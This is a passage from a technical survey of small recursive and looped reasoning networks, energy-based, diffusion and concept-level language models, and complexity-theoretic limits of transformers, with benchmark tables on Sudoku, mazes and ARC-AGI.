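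The other large contribution came from how HRM learned the ARC tasks. When solving a task, HRM receives only the test grid and an identification code, not the task's example pairs, so it must already have learned which transformation belongs to that code. It learns this by training on the example pairs, but not the test answers, of the same tasks it is later tested on. When ARC Prize removed all the other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. So HRM mostly learns a separate rule for each task during training, and it can't attempt a new task without more training.

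Training also required rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each task. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per task, but 300 worked nearly as well, and 30 came within about four points.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

If the hierarchy isn't important, a simpler network should do as well. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built one that did better. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network f and two states, a provisional answer y and a latent state z for the work that leads to it:

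z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

TRM runs this cycle three times per segment, which uses the network 21 times for a total of 42 layers. The same weights update both z and y, and the input distinguishes the two updates because it includes the puzzle x only when z is being updated. An output layer can turn y into a filled-in grid at any point, but applying it to z gives nothing meaningful.

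TRM also drops HRM's one-step gradient approximation, which turned out to be the most important of TRM's changes. HRM makes only four updates before applying the approximation, and Jolicoeur-Martineau shows that its states are still changing by then. TRM instead runs the first two cycles without a training signal and backpropagates through all seven updates of the third.

| Version of TRM | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
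|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5 |
| Six latent states plus an answer | 77.6 |
| Two cycles of two z updates | 73.7 |
| One state | 71.9 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5 |

The 87.4% comes from a version with 5 million parameters that replaces attention with a fixed pattern of connections between cells. That version solved no mazes. With attention and 7 million parameters, TRM scored 74.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The TRM paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

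Like HRM, however, TRM depends on identification codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tests the released network and reports that its accuracy drops to zero without the right code. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each test grid adds almost 11 points to the network's first-attempt score.

### Why smaller networks did better

Adding layers made TRM worse, which is odd because larger networks usually generalise better. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises the small training set, while a tiny network applied repeatedly gets the necessary depth with less capacity to memorise. The paper has no theory to support this guess.

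Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) provide some evidence for this guess in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. Their one-state version of TRM solved more than 99% of the training puzzles but ended at only 52–57% on new ones. They think a separate answer state, y, helps because it changes slowly. Intermediate results reach the output only through y, which limits how directly the network can fit the training answers.

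They tested the idea with a network that has a single state, part of which changes slowly. Each number in the state is a running average of the network's outputs, and the averages range from keeping only the latest output to spanning about 49 updates. The output layer reads only the slower half of the state. This network beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme with the same data, parameters and computation, and it scored 5.4 points above TRM's published result on ARC-AGI-1. So the network doesn't need two states, but it does seem to need some delay between its intermediate work and its answer.

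These experiments suggest that small recursive networks do well on Sudoku because repeating the same few operations many times helps solve it, and a loop allows this without adding weights. Deep supervision also trains the network to repair its own drafts, and the altered copies make memorising harder. This explanation fits some puzzles better than others. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several of these networks in six domains and finds that a hierarchy, a larger repeated block and extra computation after training each help in some domains but not others.

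### When later loops undo the answer

Running a network for longer gives it more chances to make mistakes as well as fix them. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran an attention-based TRM on Sudoku-Extreme for 72 cycles. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 cycles, or 468 layers, and fell to 58.1% by the end. In the second half of the run, the network changed about a fifth of its correct entries to wrong ones at least once. Almost 20% of a set of puzzles it had already solved were wrong again 36 cycles later.

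This is the latent overthinking that also affects Ouro when it runs more loops than it was trained for. Li and colleagues trace it to the way TRM passes on its state. Each new output replaces the old one, so a correct deduction is kept only if every later pass reproduces it.

Their network, InfiLoop, keeps a weighted average of past outputs instead. If h is the state and oₜ is the latest output, the update is

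hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ (oₜ − hₜ₋₁), with γₜ = eₜ / (β Dₜ₋₁ + eₜ)

Here eₜ is a learned score for the new output, Dₜ₋₁ is the total weight of the earlier ones, and β is a number below 1 that makes old outputs gradually count for less. If the earlier outputs have a remaining weight of 9, a new output with a score of 1 moves the state a tenth of the way towards it, while one with a score of 81 moves it nine tenths of the way. The network has to store only the average and the total weight, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops.

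InfiLoop learns its scores only from the usual training loss, but they come to follow correctness. The average step γ is about 0.40 while the network is searching for a solution and rises to 0.91 on the update that completes the puzzle. Every puzzle that InfiLoop solved in the comparison with TRM was still solved 36 cycles later. Averaging alone accounts for much of the improvement. At 1,872 layers, a version that gave every output the same score reached 84.1%, compared with 90.9% for the full design.

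InfiLoop has 7 million parameters, like the attention version of TRM. It scored 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, 87.4% on Maze-Hard, 49.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC figures are pass@2, which counts a task as solved if either of two attempts is right.

Li and colleagues also ran InfiLoop far beyond the 504 layers it used in training. This test used a separate, fixed sample of Sudokus, so its scores aren't comparable with the 97.9%. Accuracy was 90.9% at 1,872 layers, 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.7% at 24,960. InfiLoop keeps improving past 20,000 layers, but the last 21,000 added only about 0.3 points.

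Models without this fix don't always overthink. In the same test, a TRM that the researchers retrained with the original recipe reached 83.7% at 24,960 layers, although it normally scores about 74%. Glass and colleagues also cite a study in which TRM solved more hard Sudokus when it ran far longer than in training. Overthinking may depend on the particular training run as well as the design.

Looped language models vary in a similar way. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), versions of Ouro given extra reasoning training usually predict the words of a prompt best after the first or second loop, while Parcae improves over its first few loops and then stays level. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem in written reasoning, where models reach a correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one.

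### Longer runs, shorter runs and several runs

How much a network needs its loops after training depends on the puzzle. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a shortcut that predicts roughly where the state will end up and then runs only the final part of the computation. CHARM, a newer puzzle solver, scored 36.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with all 16 loops and 35.1% with the shortcut, which was about eight times as fast. On Sudoku-Extreme, the shortcut reduced InfiLoop's score from 92.3% to 71.5%.

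Wang and colleagues had seen the same difference in HRM, which gained a lot on Sudoku from extra segments but very little on ARC. They suggest that ARC solutions usually take only a few transformations, whereas a hard Sudoku requires a long search.

Another way to use extra computation is to make several attempts. TRM always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so later methods add noise to make the attempts differ. Glass and colleagues describe one, Probabilistic TRM, that takes the halting estimate, which was learned for deciding when to stop, and uses it to choose the answer most likely to be right. This method reaches 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme.

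### How language models compare now

In 2025, these networks were attractive mainly because they beat much larger language models, but on ARC-AGI they no longer do. In results ARC Prize published in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 93.8%. InfiLoop's 49.1% and 13.6% are far behind, and so is CHARM's 36.0%. The comparison is inexact because the small networks' scores are mostly on public tasks, but the gap is too large for that to matter. The language models can also work directly from a task's examples, without training on them first.

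Models are harder to compare on Sudoku-Extreme. InfiLoop's paper still lists DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini-high, which all score zero. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are little guide to how current ones would do. A language model that can run code could also write a conventional Sudoku solver.

The small networks still take little compute to train. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for Sudoku on a single graphics card, generally in under 36 hours. Some looped designs need much more. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) estimates that a plain looped transformer would need about 97 days on eight graphics cards to train for ARC-AGI, compared with five days for the paper's own recursive model.

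### Bringing the recursion to language

Each network learns one family of puzzles, in which every puzzle has a single correct grid. The network can also revise any cell based on all the others, while a language model that writes from left to right can't revise earlier tokens based on later ones.

In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) adapted TRM to predict text one character at a time. They prevented each position from attending to later ones and reset the states on every forward pass. They compared it with other small models on copying, reversing and adding strings, giving every model the same number of passes through a transformer block. An ordinary transformer got 100% of characters right on copying and reversing and 80% on addition. The adapted TRM got 10–12% on all three tasks, close to chance.

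The models were tiny and the tasks were simple, so the failure doesn't rule out larger versions. Resetting the states may also matter, because it removes the refinement from one segment to the next, which ARC Prize found to be the most valuable part of HRM.

Sapient had more success with HRM-Text, a language model with 1 billion parameters. For each token, it runs the fast module three times and the slow module once, then repeats the sequence. It still writes its answers as text. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 60.7% on MMLU, competitive with open models two to seven times its size that were trained on at least 100 times as many tokens.

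Most of the improvement came from changes to the training that would work without recursion. HRM-Text learns only from instructions paired with responses, which are much closer to test questions than ordinary web text is. It also predicts only the responses, and every word of an instruction can attend to every other. The researchers added these changes one at a time, with the same training computation throughout:

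| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts instructions and responses | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Transformer that predicts responses only | 69.8 | 47.7 |
| The same, with full attention within instructions | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| HRM with both changes | 84.5 | 60.7 |

On GSM8K, the training changes added about 27 points and the recursive design added another nine, a substantial gain for the same amount of compute. HRM also scored 82.2% on DROP, a reading test, compared with 76.2% for a plain looped transformer, so looping doesn't account for all of its advantage. TRM's shared network, which had helped on puzzles, was unstable in training at this size. Other researchers have since used the HRM-Text architecture for *Mimir* (2026), a language model with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

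Better-controlled experiments raise doubts about whether the two speeds help. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained looped language models with 730 million parameters and varied one design choice at a time. Separate fast and slow states made the models more complicated without reliably improving them. Looping only the middle layers, as Huginn does, helped more than looping the whole stack, and raised the MATH-500 score from 20.8% to 32.8%. These results don't settle the question for HRM-Text, which gives each state its own module with separate weights.

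## Can a model revise a whole answer instead of predicting one token at a time?

When an autoregressive language model makes a mistake, it can write a correction, but the mistake stays in the text. Researchers have tried several ways to give language models more of the freedom to revise that HRM and TRM have on grids. These designs often also produce many tokens in parallel, so it is easy to mistake speed for deliberation. One test is whether more steps on the same problem improve the answer, or whether the design mainly reaches a similar answer in fewer sequential passes.

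### Scoring a draft and improving it

An energy-based model takes an input x and a candidate answer y and returns a single number, the energy E(x, y). Training makes this number low when the two fit together and high when they don't. The approach relies on the difference in difficulty between checking an answer and finding one, since checking is often easier. In a maze, for example, it is easier to check whether a proposed path crosses a wall than to find a path to the exit.

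The score also provides a way to improve the answer. The gradient of E with respect to y gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so the software moves y a little in the opposite direction:

yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ − α ∇E(x, yᵢ)

Here α is the step size. This is gradient descent, the same procedure used to train networks, except that it updates the answer while the weights stay fixed.

Suppose a model has learned that the right answer is double the input, and its energy is E(x, y) = (y − 2x)². The gradient is then 2(y − 2x). With x = 3, a first guess of 0 and a step size of 0.25, the descent goes like this:

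| Step | Answer y | Energy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | −12 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | −3 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 0.56 | −1.5 |

Each step halves the distance to 6. With a step size of 1, the answer would jump between 0 and 12 forever. A real energy function has thousands of dimensions and may have low points at wrong answers, where the descent can get stuck.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues built language models on this principle in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025). In these models, y is a provisional set of probabilities for the next token. It starts random, and a few descent steps improve it before the model moves on to the next position. The model therefore revises its prediction for only one token at a time and can't go back to an earlier token.

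Training compares the final prediction with the token that came next. Correcting the weights means working back through the descent steps, and because each step already uses a gradient, this requires computing gradients of gradients. With two descent steps, training takes about 6.7 times as much arithmetic as training an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same text.

The models had between 6 million and 708 million parameters, not counting the token table. Gladstone and colleagues report a scaling rate up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's, meaning that loss fell more steeply as training grew, not that the models made 35% fewer errors. Measured against training computation, the rate was only slightly higher. In one direct comparison, the energy-based model still did worse, with a perplexity of 33.4 on its training corpus against the transformer's 31.4. The claim that such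 models would outperform transformers at the size of today's leading systems therefore depends on extrapolating these trends far beyond the sizes tested.

The evidence for deliberation comes from models with no more than 49 million parameters. Taking extra descent steps and choosing the lowest-energy prediction from several attempts reduced perplexity by up to 29% on text unlike the training data. The ordinary transformer didn't improve, but it couldn't make a second pass over the same token, so a looped transformer would have been a more informative comparison. On a test of closing nested brackets, extra steps alone reduced perplexity by 7%, and choosing between attempts as well raised the reduction to 19%. Thinking longer improved text prediction, but the models were too small to solve many of the problems or to benefit from a chain of thought.

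A larger study gives weaker evidence that deliberation helps. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained energy-based language models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their models apply the descent to a hidden vector, which then helps an ordinary output layer choose the next token. The largest averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a GPT-style model trained on the same corpus. But it took only one descent step per token, so the improvement can't come from refinement over many steps. The comparison also controlled for the amount of training text but not for computation. Pu and colleagues couldn't train a much larger model because it had to fit on one processor. Current software for splitting a model across several processors doesn't handle gradients of gradients efficiently. They leave scoring a whole block of text at once to future work.

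### Where energy does guide a whole answer

On puzzles, the same idea does revise whole answers. The network in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) keeps a hidden state for the whole grid and improves it by descent. With 1.8 million parameters, it solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single attempt, compared with 97.9% for InfiLoop, which is about four times as large. Both scored 87.4% on Maze-Hard.

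A network like TRM learns its update directly and needs a separate output to estimate whether it has finished. Here the energy does all of these jobs:

- Its gradient supplies the next revision.
- The descent stops when the gradient is nearly zero, which cut computation by a factor of about 11 with no loss of accuracy.
- The software can make several attempts and keep the one with the lowest energy. Five attempts raised accuracy to 99.9%.

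To test whether the energy mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced the descent with a directly learned update and left everything else unchanged. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. However, the rest of the method was designed for energy descent, and InfiLoop scored far above 60% using a learned update with a method designed for it. The training penalty that discourages the network from settling on wrong answers was just as important, since accuracy dropped to 45.3% without it.

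This network passes the test for deliberation. It was trained with only four iterations, but its accuracy kept rising when it ran for longer, by smaller and smaller amounts.

Energy-based models have trouble when a question has many good answers. Gladstone and colleagues found that their method produced blurred images for captions that fit hundreds of different pictures, probably because training merged the low-energy points into one. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by running several descents in parallel and training the one that comes closest to a valid solution. On a puzzle that asks for ten queens on a 10×10 board with none attacking another, twenty attempts with their method found 92.0% of the distinct solutions that twenty attempts could have found, compared with 57.5% for an earlier recursive network.

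Energies can also be added. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned a single constraint, that a row of a chessboard must hold exactly one queen. Adding the energies for all the constraints gives a score for the full puzzle, and minimising that score solves it. Ordinary prose doesn't break down into constraints as neatly, and Chen and colleagues have tested their own method only on puzzles.

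### Filling in a masked text

Diffusion language models have gone much further with text. Like LaDiR, they start from noise and remove it step by step, but the most common kind uses masked tokens as the noise in place of random vectors. During training, the software hides a random share t of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the rest:

loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | partly masked text), summed over the masked positions

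The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all, so the network trains on both nearly complete and nearly blank texts. Heavily masked texts have more terms in the sum, and dividing by t keeps them from dominating.

To answer a question, a typical model works as follows:

1. The software places a row of mask tokens after the question.
2. One forward pass predicts every masked token. Each position can attend to the text on both sides of it.
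3. The software keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the other positions masked.
4. The network runs again on the partly filled text, and this continues until no masks are left.

Filling several positions at once can produce mismatched tokens because the model chooses each one separately. Suppose a sentence could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles. The first position gets "New" or "Los" with equal probability, and the second gets "York" or "Angeles". If the model fills both in the same pass, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one position before the other avoids this but takes another pass.

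The number of passes therefore determines both speed and quality. A 32-layer autoregressive model needs 256 passes to write 256 tokens, or 8,192 sequential layer steps. A diffusion model of the same depth that fills four tokens per pass needs only 64 passes, or 2,048 sequential layer steps. Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026) note in *Next-Concept Modeling* that cutting the number of passes further can seriously damage quality. Gladstone and colleagues add that diffusion models typically stop improving when they use more steps than they had in training. For ordinary text, then, the main benefit of diffusion is speed.

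Even the speed gain is smaller than the number of passes suggests. Each pass processes the whole text, and the usual cache doesn't work directly because a change at one position can alter the hidden states at all the others.

### What the freedom is worth on puzzles

The results are very different when every part of an answer constrains every other part. Kumbong and colleagues compare small models, most with 25 or 29 million parameters, on Sudokus with 40, 35 or 30 given digits. The scores are the percentage of boards solved completely:

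| Model | Passes | 40 digits | 35 digits | 30 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| MDLM (masked diffusion) | 128 | 92.0 | 77.1 | 30.2 |
| DUO (diffusion from random tokens) | 128 | 96.3 | 84.7 | 58.4 |

All three models use the same number of passes, so the diffusion models' advantage doesn't come from computing for longer. The autoregressive model has to fill the cells in reading order, and the first empty cell may be one of the hardest. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports an even larger gap between models with equal numbers of parameters. The autoregressive models stayed at 0% throughout training, while the best diffusion models solved nearly every puzzle.

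Much of the benefit comes from the order in which a model fills the cells. Some cells follow directly from the given digits, and filling them makes others easy. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) labels each cell by the round in which it first becomes solvable, and a model trained with these labels solves more puzzles than a standard masked model. The order can also be chosen after training. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), doing so raised one masked model's accuracy on Sudoku from under 7% to about 90%. The model then outperformed autoregressive models with seven times as many parameters, even though they had been trained on cells in the order a solver would fill them. The survey warns that being free to choose the order can hurt open-ended reasoning.

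Many of these models can choose the order in which they fill in tokens but do little revising. In a standard masked model, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. A wrong digit then skews every later pass, much as it would in an autoregressive model. DUO starts with random tokens instead of masks and can replace any of them at any step. This may be why it solves nearly twice as many of the hardest boards as MDLM, though their training also differs.

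Many practical systems generate text in blocks and freeze each block before starting the next, so that they can cache the finished ones. They therefore can't revise earlier blocks, just as a model that predicts one token at a time can't revise earlier tokens. In the comparison from *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, a model that treated each row of a Sudoku as a block did worse, because it had to finish a row before it could work out what the columns below required.

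### Diffusion at full size

The survey describes two well-known open models from 2025. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. Dream has 7 billion parameters and started from the weights of an autoregressive model of the same size. Dream performs about as well as that model on standard benchmarks and clearly better on Sudoku and Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. Companies now also offer diffusion models as products, including Inception Labs' Mercury and Google's DiffusionGemma (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

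A large model can have the freedom to plan without having learned to use it. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists scores for the instruction-trained LLaDA on 4×4 Sudokus, which are far easier than the usual kind. The model solved between 6% and 28% of them, depending on how much text it could generate. After reinforcement learning with a method called SPG, it solved up to 94%. The architecture didn't change, so training accounts for most of the difference.

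Diffusion is less suited to problems with a long chain of dependent steps. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), an autoregressive model writes a short plan in words, and a diffusion model then fills in the solution. The plans helped most with problems that require several reasoning steps in sequence. They made results worse on Sudoku, because advice such as "use elimination" took up space without helping to fill any particular cell.

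There is some evidence that a large diffusion model revises its text. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found cases of retroactive self-correction, where the model repairs something earlier in its draft. They also found that it can predict the length of its response early on, and that it writes code in an order other than left to right. These behaviours look more like planning than anything a left-to-right model can do with its output, but finding them doesn't show how much they improve the answers.

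Other diffusion models work on continuous vectors and convert them to tokens at the end, so a word can change gradually before it is fixed. This has taken a lot of computation. The survey cites one such model that needed about 20 times as much as an autoregressive model to perform equally well. A newer one called Sigma, which comes in 3 and 8 billion parameter versions, is competitive on maths and coding, but it started from autoregressive weights and generates its text block by block.

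### Predicting something larger than a token

A writer often knows roughly what the next sentence will say before choosing the words. Some models imitate this by first predicting a unit larger than a token. In Meta's 2024 Large Concept Model, that unit was a sentence. An encoder turned each sentence into a vector, the model predicted the next sentence's vector, and a decoder turned the prediction back into words.

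If a model predicts the next sentence's vector directly, the result may not correspond to any sensible sentence. When two quite different sentences could come next, the prediction with the smallest average error lies halfway between their vectors. Next-token prediction avoids this because it gives each possible token its own probability.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, addresses this with a model that learns a vocabulary of concepts. A "concept" here is the average of the hidden states at four consecutive tokens, regardless of where they fall in a sentence. The model divides this average into 32 segments and learns 128 typical vectors for each. It then predicts the next concept as a weighted mixture of these vectors, which keeps the prediction close to concepts in its training data.

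The model still writes one token at a time. Sixteen layers process the tokens, eight more predict the next concept, and a final sixteen use that prediction to help choose the next four tokens. All the parts train together on the loss

L = L_token + α L_concept + β L_vocabulary

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second is the squared distance between the predicted concept and the actual one, and the third fits the typical vectors to the hidden states.

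The model has 8.9 billion parameters and trained on 5.73 trillion tokens, the same data as its baseline, OLMo-3-7B. It reached the baseline's final loss after about half the tokens. Its advantage on benchmarks shrank after a second stage of training on more carefully selected text:

| Score (%) | OLMo-3, stage 1 | With concepts, stage 1 | OLMo-3, stage 2 | With concepts, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
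| Overall average | 46.6 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | 39.3 | 45.3 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| MMLU | 62.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 27.1 | 31.4 | 49.3 | 45.6 |

The concept model is also larger than OLMo-3-7B. In a shorter test over 200 billion tokens, it used 85% of the computation of an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but only came close to matching its training loss. That reduction in computation is worthwhile, and it comes from running the concept layers on a sequence a quarter as long. The model still predicts each concept once and never revises it, so it isn't deliberating.

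### From a rough outline to exact words

Kumbong and colleagues propose Next-Concept Modeling, a design that does not generate text from left to right. It first learns to describe a text at several levels of detail. The first level has only a few codes for the whole text, and each later level uses more codes to correct what the earlier levels have built up. If the text were the single number 7.3, the first level might store 8, the second −1 and the third +0.3.

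A second network then learns to generate the levels in order. If rₖ stands for all the codes at level k and ẑₖ₋₁ for the sum of the earlier levels, the probability of a text's codes is

p(r₁, …, r_K) = ∏ₖ p(rₖ | ẑₖ₋₁)

This has the same form as the product for ordinary text, with levels in place of tokens. The network predicts all the codes within a level at once. These codes could clash, as "New" and "Angeles" did, but the next level can correct the sum. Training teaches the network to make such corrections by replacing some of the earlier codes with wrong ones.

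On Sudokus with 30 given digits, a 25-million-parameter version solved 86.1% in 12 passes. The best diffusion model in the comparison, FMLM+, solved 81.3% in 16 passes, and the autoregressive model solved 1.0% in 128. With 40 given digits, the new model solved 99.5%. Kumbong and colleagues suggest that settling the overall structure first helps with planning. The Sudoku scores fit that explanation, but a Sudoku has no obvious outline, and the model's ability to correct every cell at each level could explain the scores equally well.

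The language models are small, with around 100 million parameters for most tasks. On news summarization, the model's summaries overlapped more with human-written ones than the diffusion models' summaries did, and it ran 31 times as fast as the strongest diffusion model. On German-to-English translation, it scored 22.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 24.8 for one diffusion model and 25.2 for an autoregressive model.

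The number of levels is fixed, so the model can't do more computation for a harder text. It can use the time it saves to generate several translations and keep the one most similar to the others, which raised its score to 25.2. This took 132 passes in total, about twice as many as the autoregressive model. The design is mainly useful for generating text quickly. It also has an advantage, though a narrow one so far, on problems where all parts of the answer must be consistent with each other.

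### LeCun's proposal

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more radical change, which is partly a response to the worry that small errors accumulate in token-by-token generation. LeCun argues that a model shouldn't try to predict every detail of what comes next. In a video of a street, the exact movement of each leaf is unpredictable and hardly ever matters. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore turns both the present and the future into vectors and learns to predict one from the other:

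error = ‖P(s_x, a) − s_y‖²

Here s_x represents the present, s_y represents what actually follows, a is any action taken in between, and P is the predictor. The encoder can omit the leaves from s_y, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them. But if the encoder omitted everything and gave every scene the same vector, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing, so training needs a safeguard against this.

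Such a model could plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal. If s_g represents the goal, the system searches for the actions a that minimize ‖P(s_x, a) − s_g‖². It can use gradient descent, as in the doubling example, but adjust the actions instead of the answer. Gladstone and colleagues suggest using energy-based transformers in a similar way. This would be deliberation in the full sense, because a longer search could find a better plan, provided the predictions are accurate enough.

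Researchers have built JEPAs mostly for images and video. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes learning from such targets as underexplored in language and presents its model as an extension of the principle. The model's concept loss is a squared distance between predicted and actual vectors. Like the Large Concept Model, though, this model uses only the predictive half of LeCun's proposal. It doesn't compare alternative sequences of concepts or search for one that reaches a goal before it starts writing. Predicting vectors may also help less with text than with video, since words already leave out most of the detail that a JEPA learns to ignore.

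## What can internal reasoning compute that a single pass cannot?

Looping, continuous thoughts and repeated revision all give a network more steps, but how much each step helps depends on the problem. Some problems that look sequential have shortcuts, so a few rounds of internal computation can replace a long chain of written steps.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt lists eight pointers in scrambled order, such as F→G, B→C and A→B. Together they lead from A to I, and the question is where you end up after following all eight from A.

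The obvious method looks up one pointer per round and takes eight rounds. A faster method updates every item at once. In each round, every item finds the item it points to and copies that item's pointer:

next(x) ← next(next(x))

If A points to B and B points to C, then A now points to C. Every other item has done the same, so the jumps double in length each round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. In the table, item I points to itself.

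| After round | One at a time: current item | A points to | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| 1 | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | I |
| 2 | C | E | F | G | H | I | I | I | I |
| 3 | D | **I** | I | I | I | I | I | I | I |
| 4 | E | done | | | | | | | |
| 5 | F | | | | | | | | |
| 6 | G | | | | | | | | |
| 7 | H | | | | | | | | |
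| 8 | **I** | | | | | | | | |

Doubling takes log₂ n rounds for n pointers, the same saving as when a network combines digits in pairs.

A looped transformer can use the doubling method because each item has its own position in the text and one loop updates all of them. Attention fetches the pointer stored at another position, and three loops finish the job. (In a model that attends only to earlier text, this works directly if the pointers lead backwards.)

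A model that writes out its reasoning would produce eight tokens, B through I. Doubling would reduce this only to seven, because each token records one result, and finding A's final pointer takes four results from the first round, two from the second and one from the third.

This count assumes one lookup per loop or token. Real models have many layers and can do several lookups in each, but the number is fixed, so a long enough chain still exceeds it.

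### What fixed depth rules out

The theorems describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The limit applies to any weights, so better training can't remove it.

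Several ordinary-looking tasks probably lie outside TC⁰, such as keeping track of five cups while someone shuffles them, or deciding whether a path of one-way links connects two points. The argument relies on standard conjectures that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than certain complexity classes that contain it.

The proof also assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, enough to represent a position in the text or to average over all positions. Without a limit like this, a single number could hold an unlimited amount of information and the theorem would fail.

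### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how these limits change when the model can write before it answers. The number of tokens matters a great deal:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | only problems in L, a somewhat larger class that a computer can solve with very little memory |
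| About n | any task that needs a fixed number of memory states and one reading of the input, such as the cups |
| About n² | also whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a construction in which each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Attention lets the network reconstruct the machine's memory from earlier tokens. The construction needs slightly idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions. It also needs layers that can select part of the hidden state before normalising it. The precision now grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the written steps.

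The result in the last row is the most impressive but probably the least useful, because a polynomial number of passes can be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal note that so many passes through a large model would likely be impractical.

### A few loops against a few tokens

In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tightened the result in the second row of that table, showing that about log n written steps don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a similar number of loops does help, because a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log₂ n times can track the cups and decide whether two points are connected.

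For connections, they use the doubling method, extended to points with several outgoing links. Let B_ℓ(i, j) mean that some path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. Then

B_ℓ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some k, B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true.

On the pointer chain, B₃(A, I) becomes true after three rounds, as in the table. Solving such problems by widening the network instead would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

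An ordinary transformer can do the same up to some maximum length, since a loop that runs a fixed number of times is equivalent to a stack of layers. The construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about two billion. But it also needs n³ padding tokens to hold intermediate results, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and roughly 10²⁸ for two billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

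If another standard conjecture holds, log n loops can't solve some problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A model would need many more loops or a long chain of thought to solve these.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training produces such solutions. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cup problem and measured the longest sequence each depth could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that their construction requires. Doubling the width extended it by only about seven symbols. These figures come from the best run at each size, so typical runs may do worse.

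### Matching a deeper network

If depth is what such problems need, repeating a few layers should work about as well as adding new ones. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares k layers looped L times with kL separate layers. Both take the same amount of computation, but the looped network has 1/L as many layer weights.

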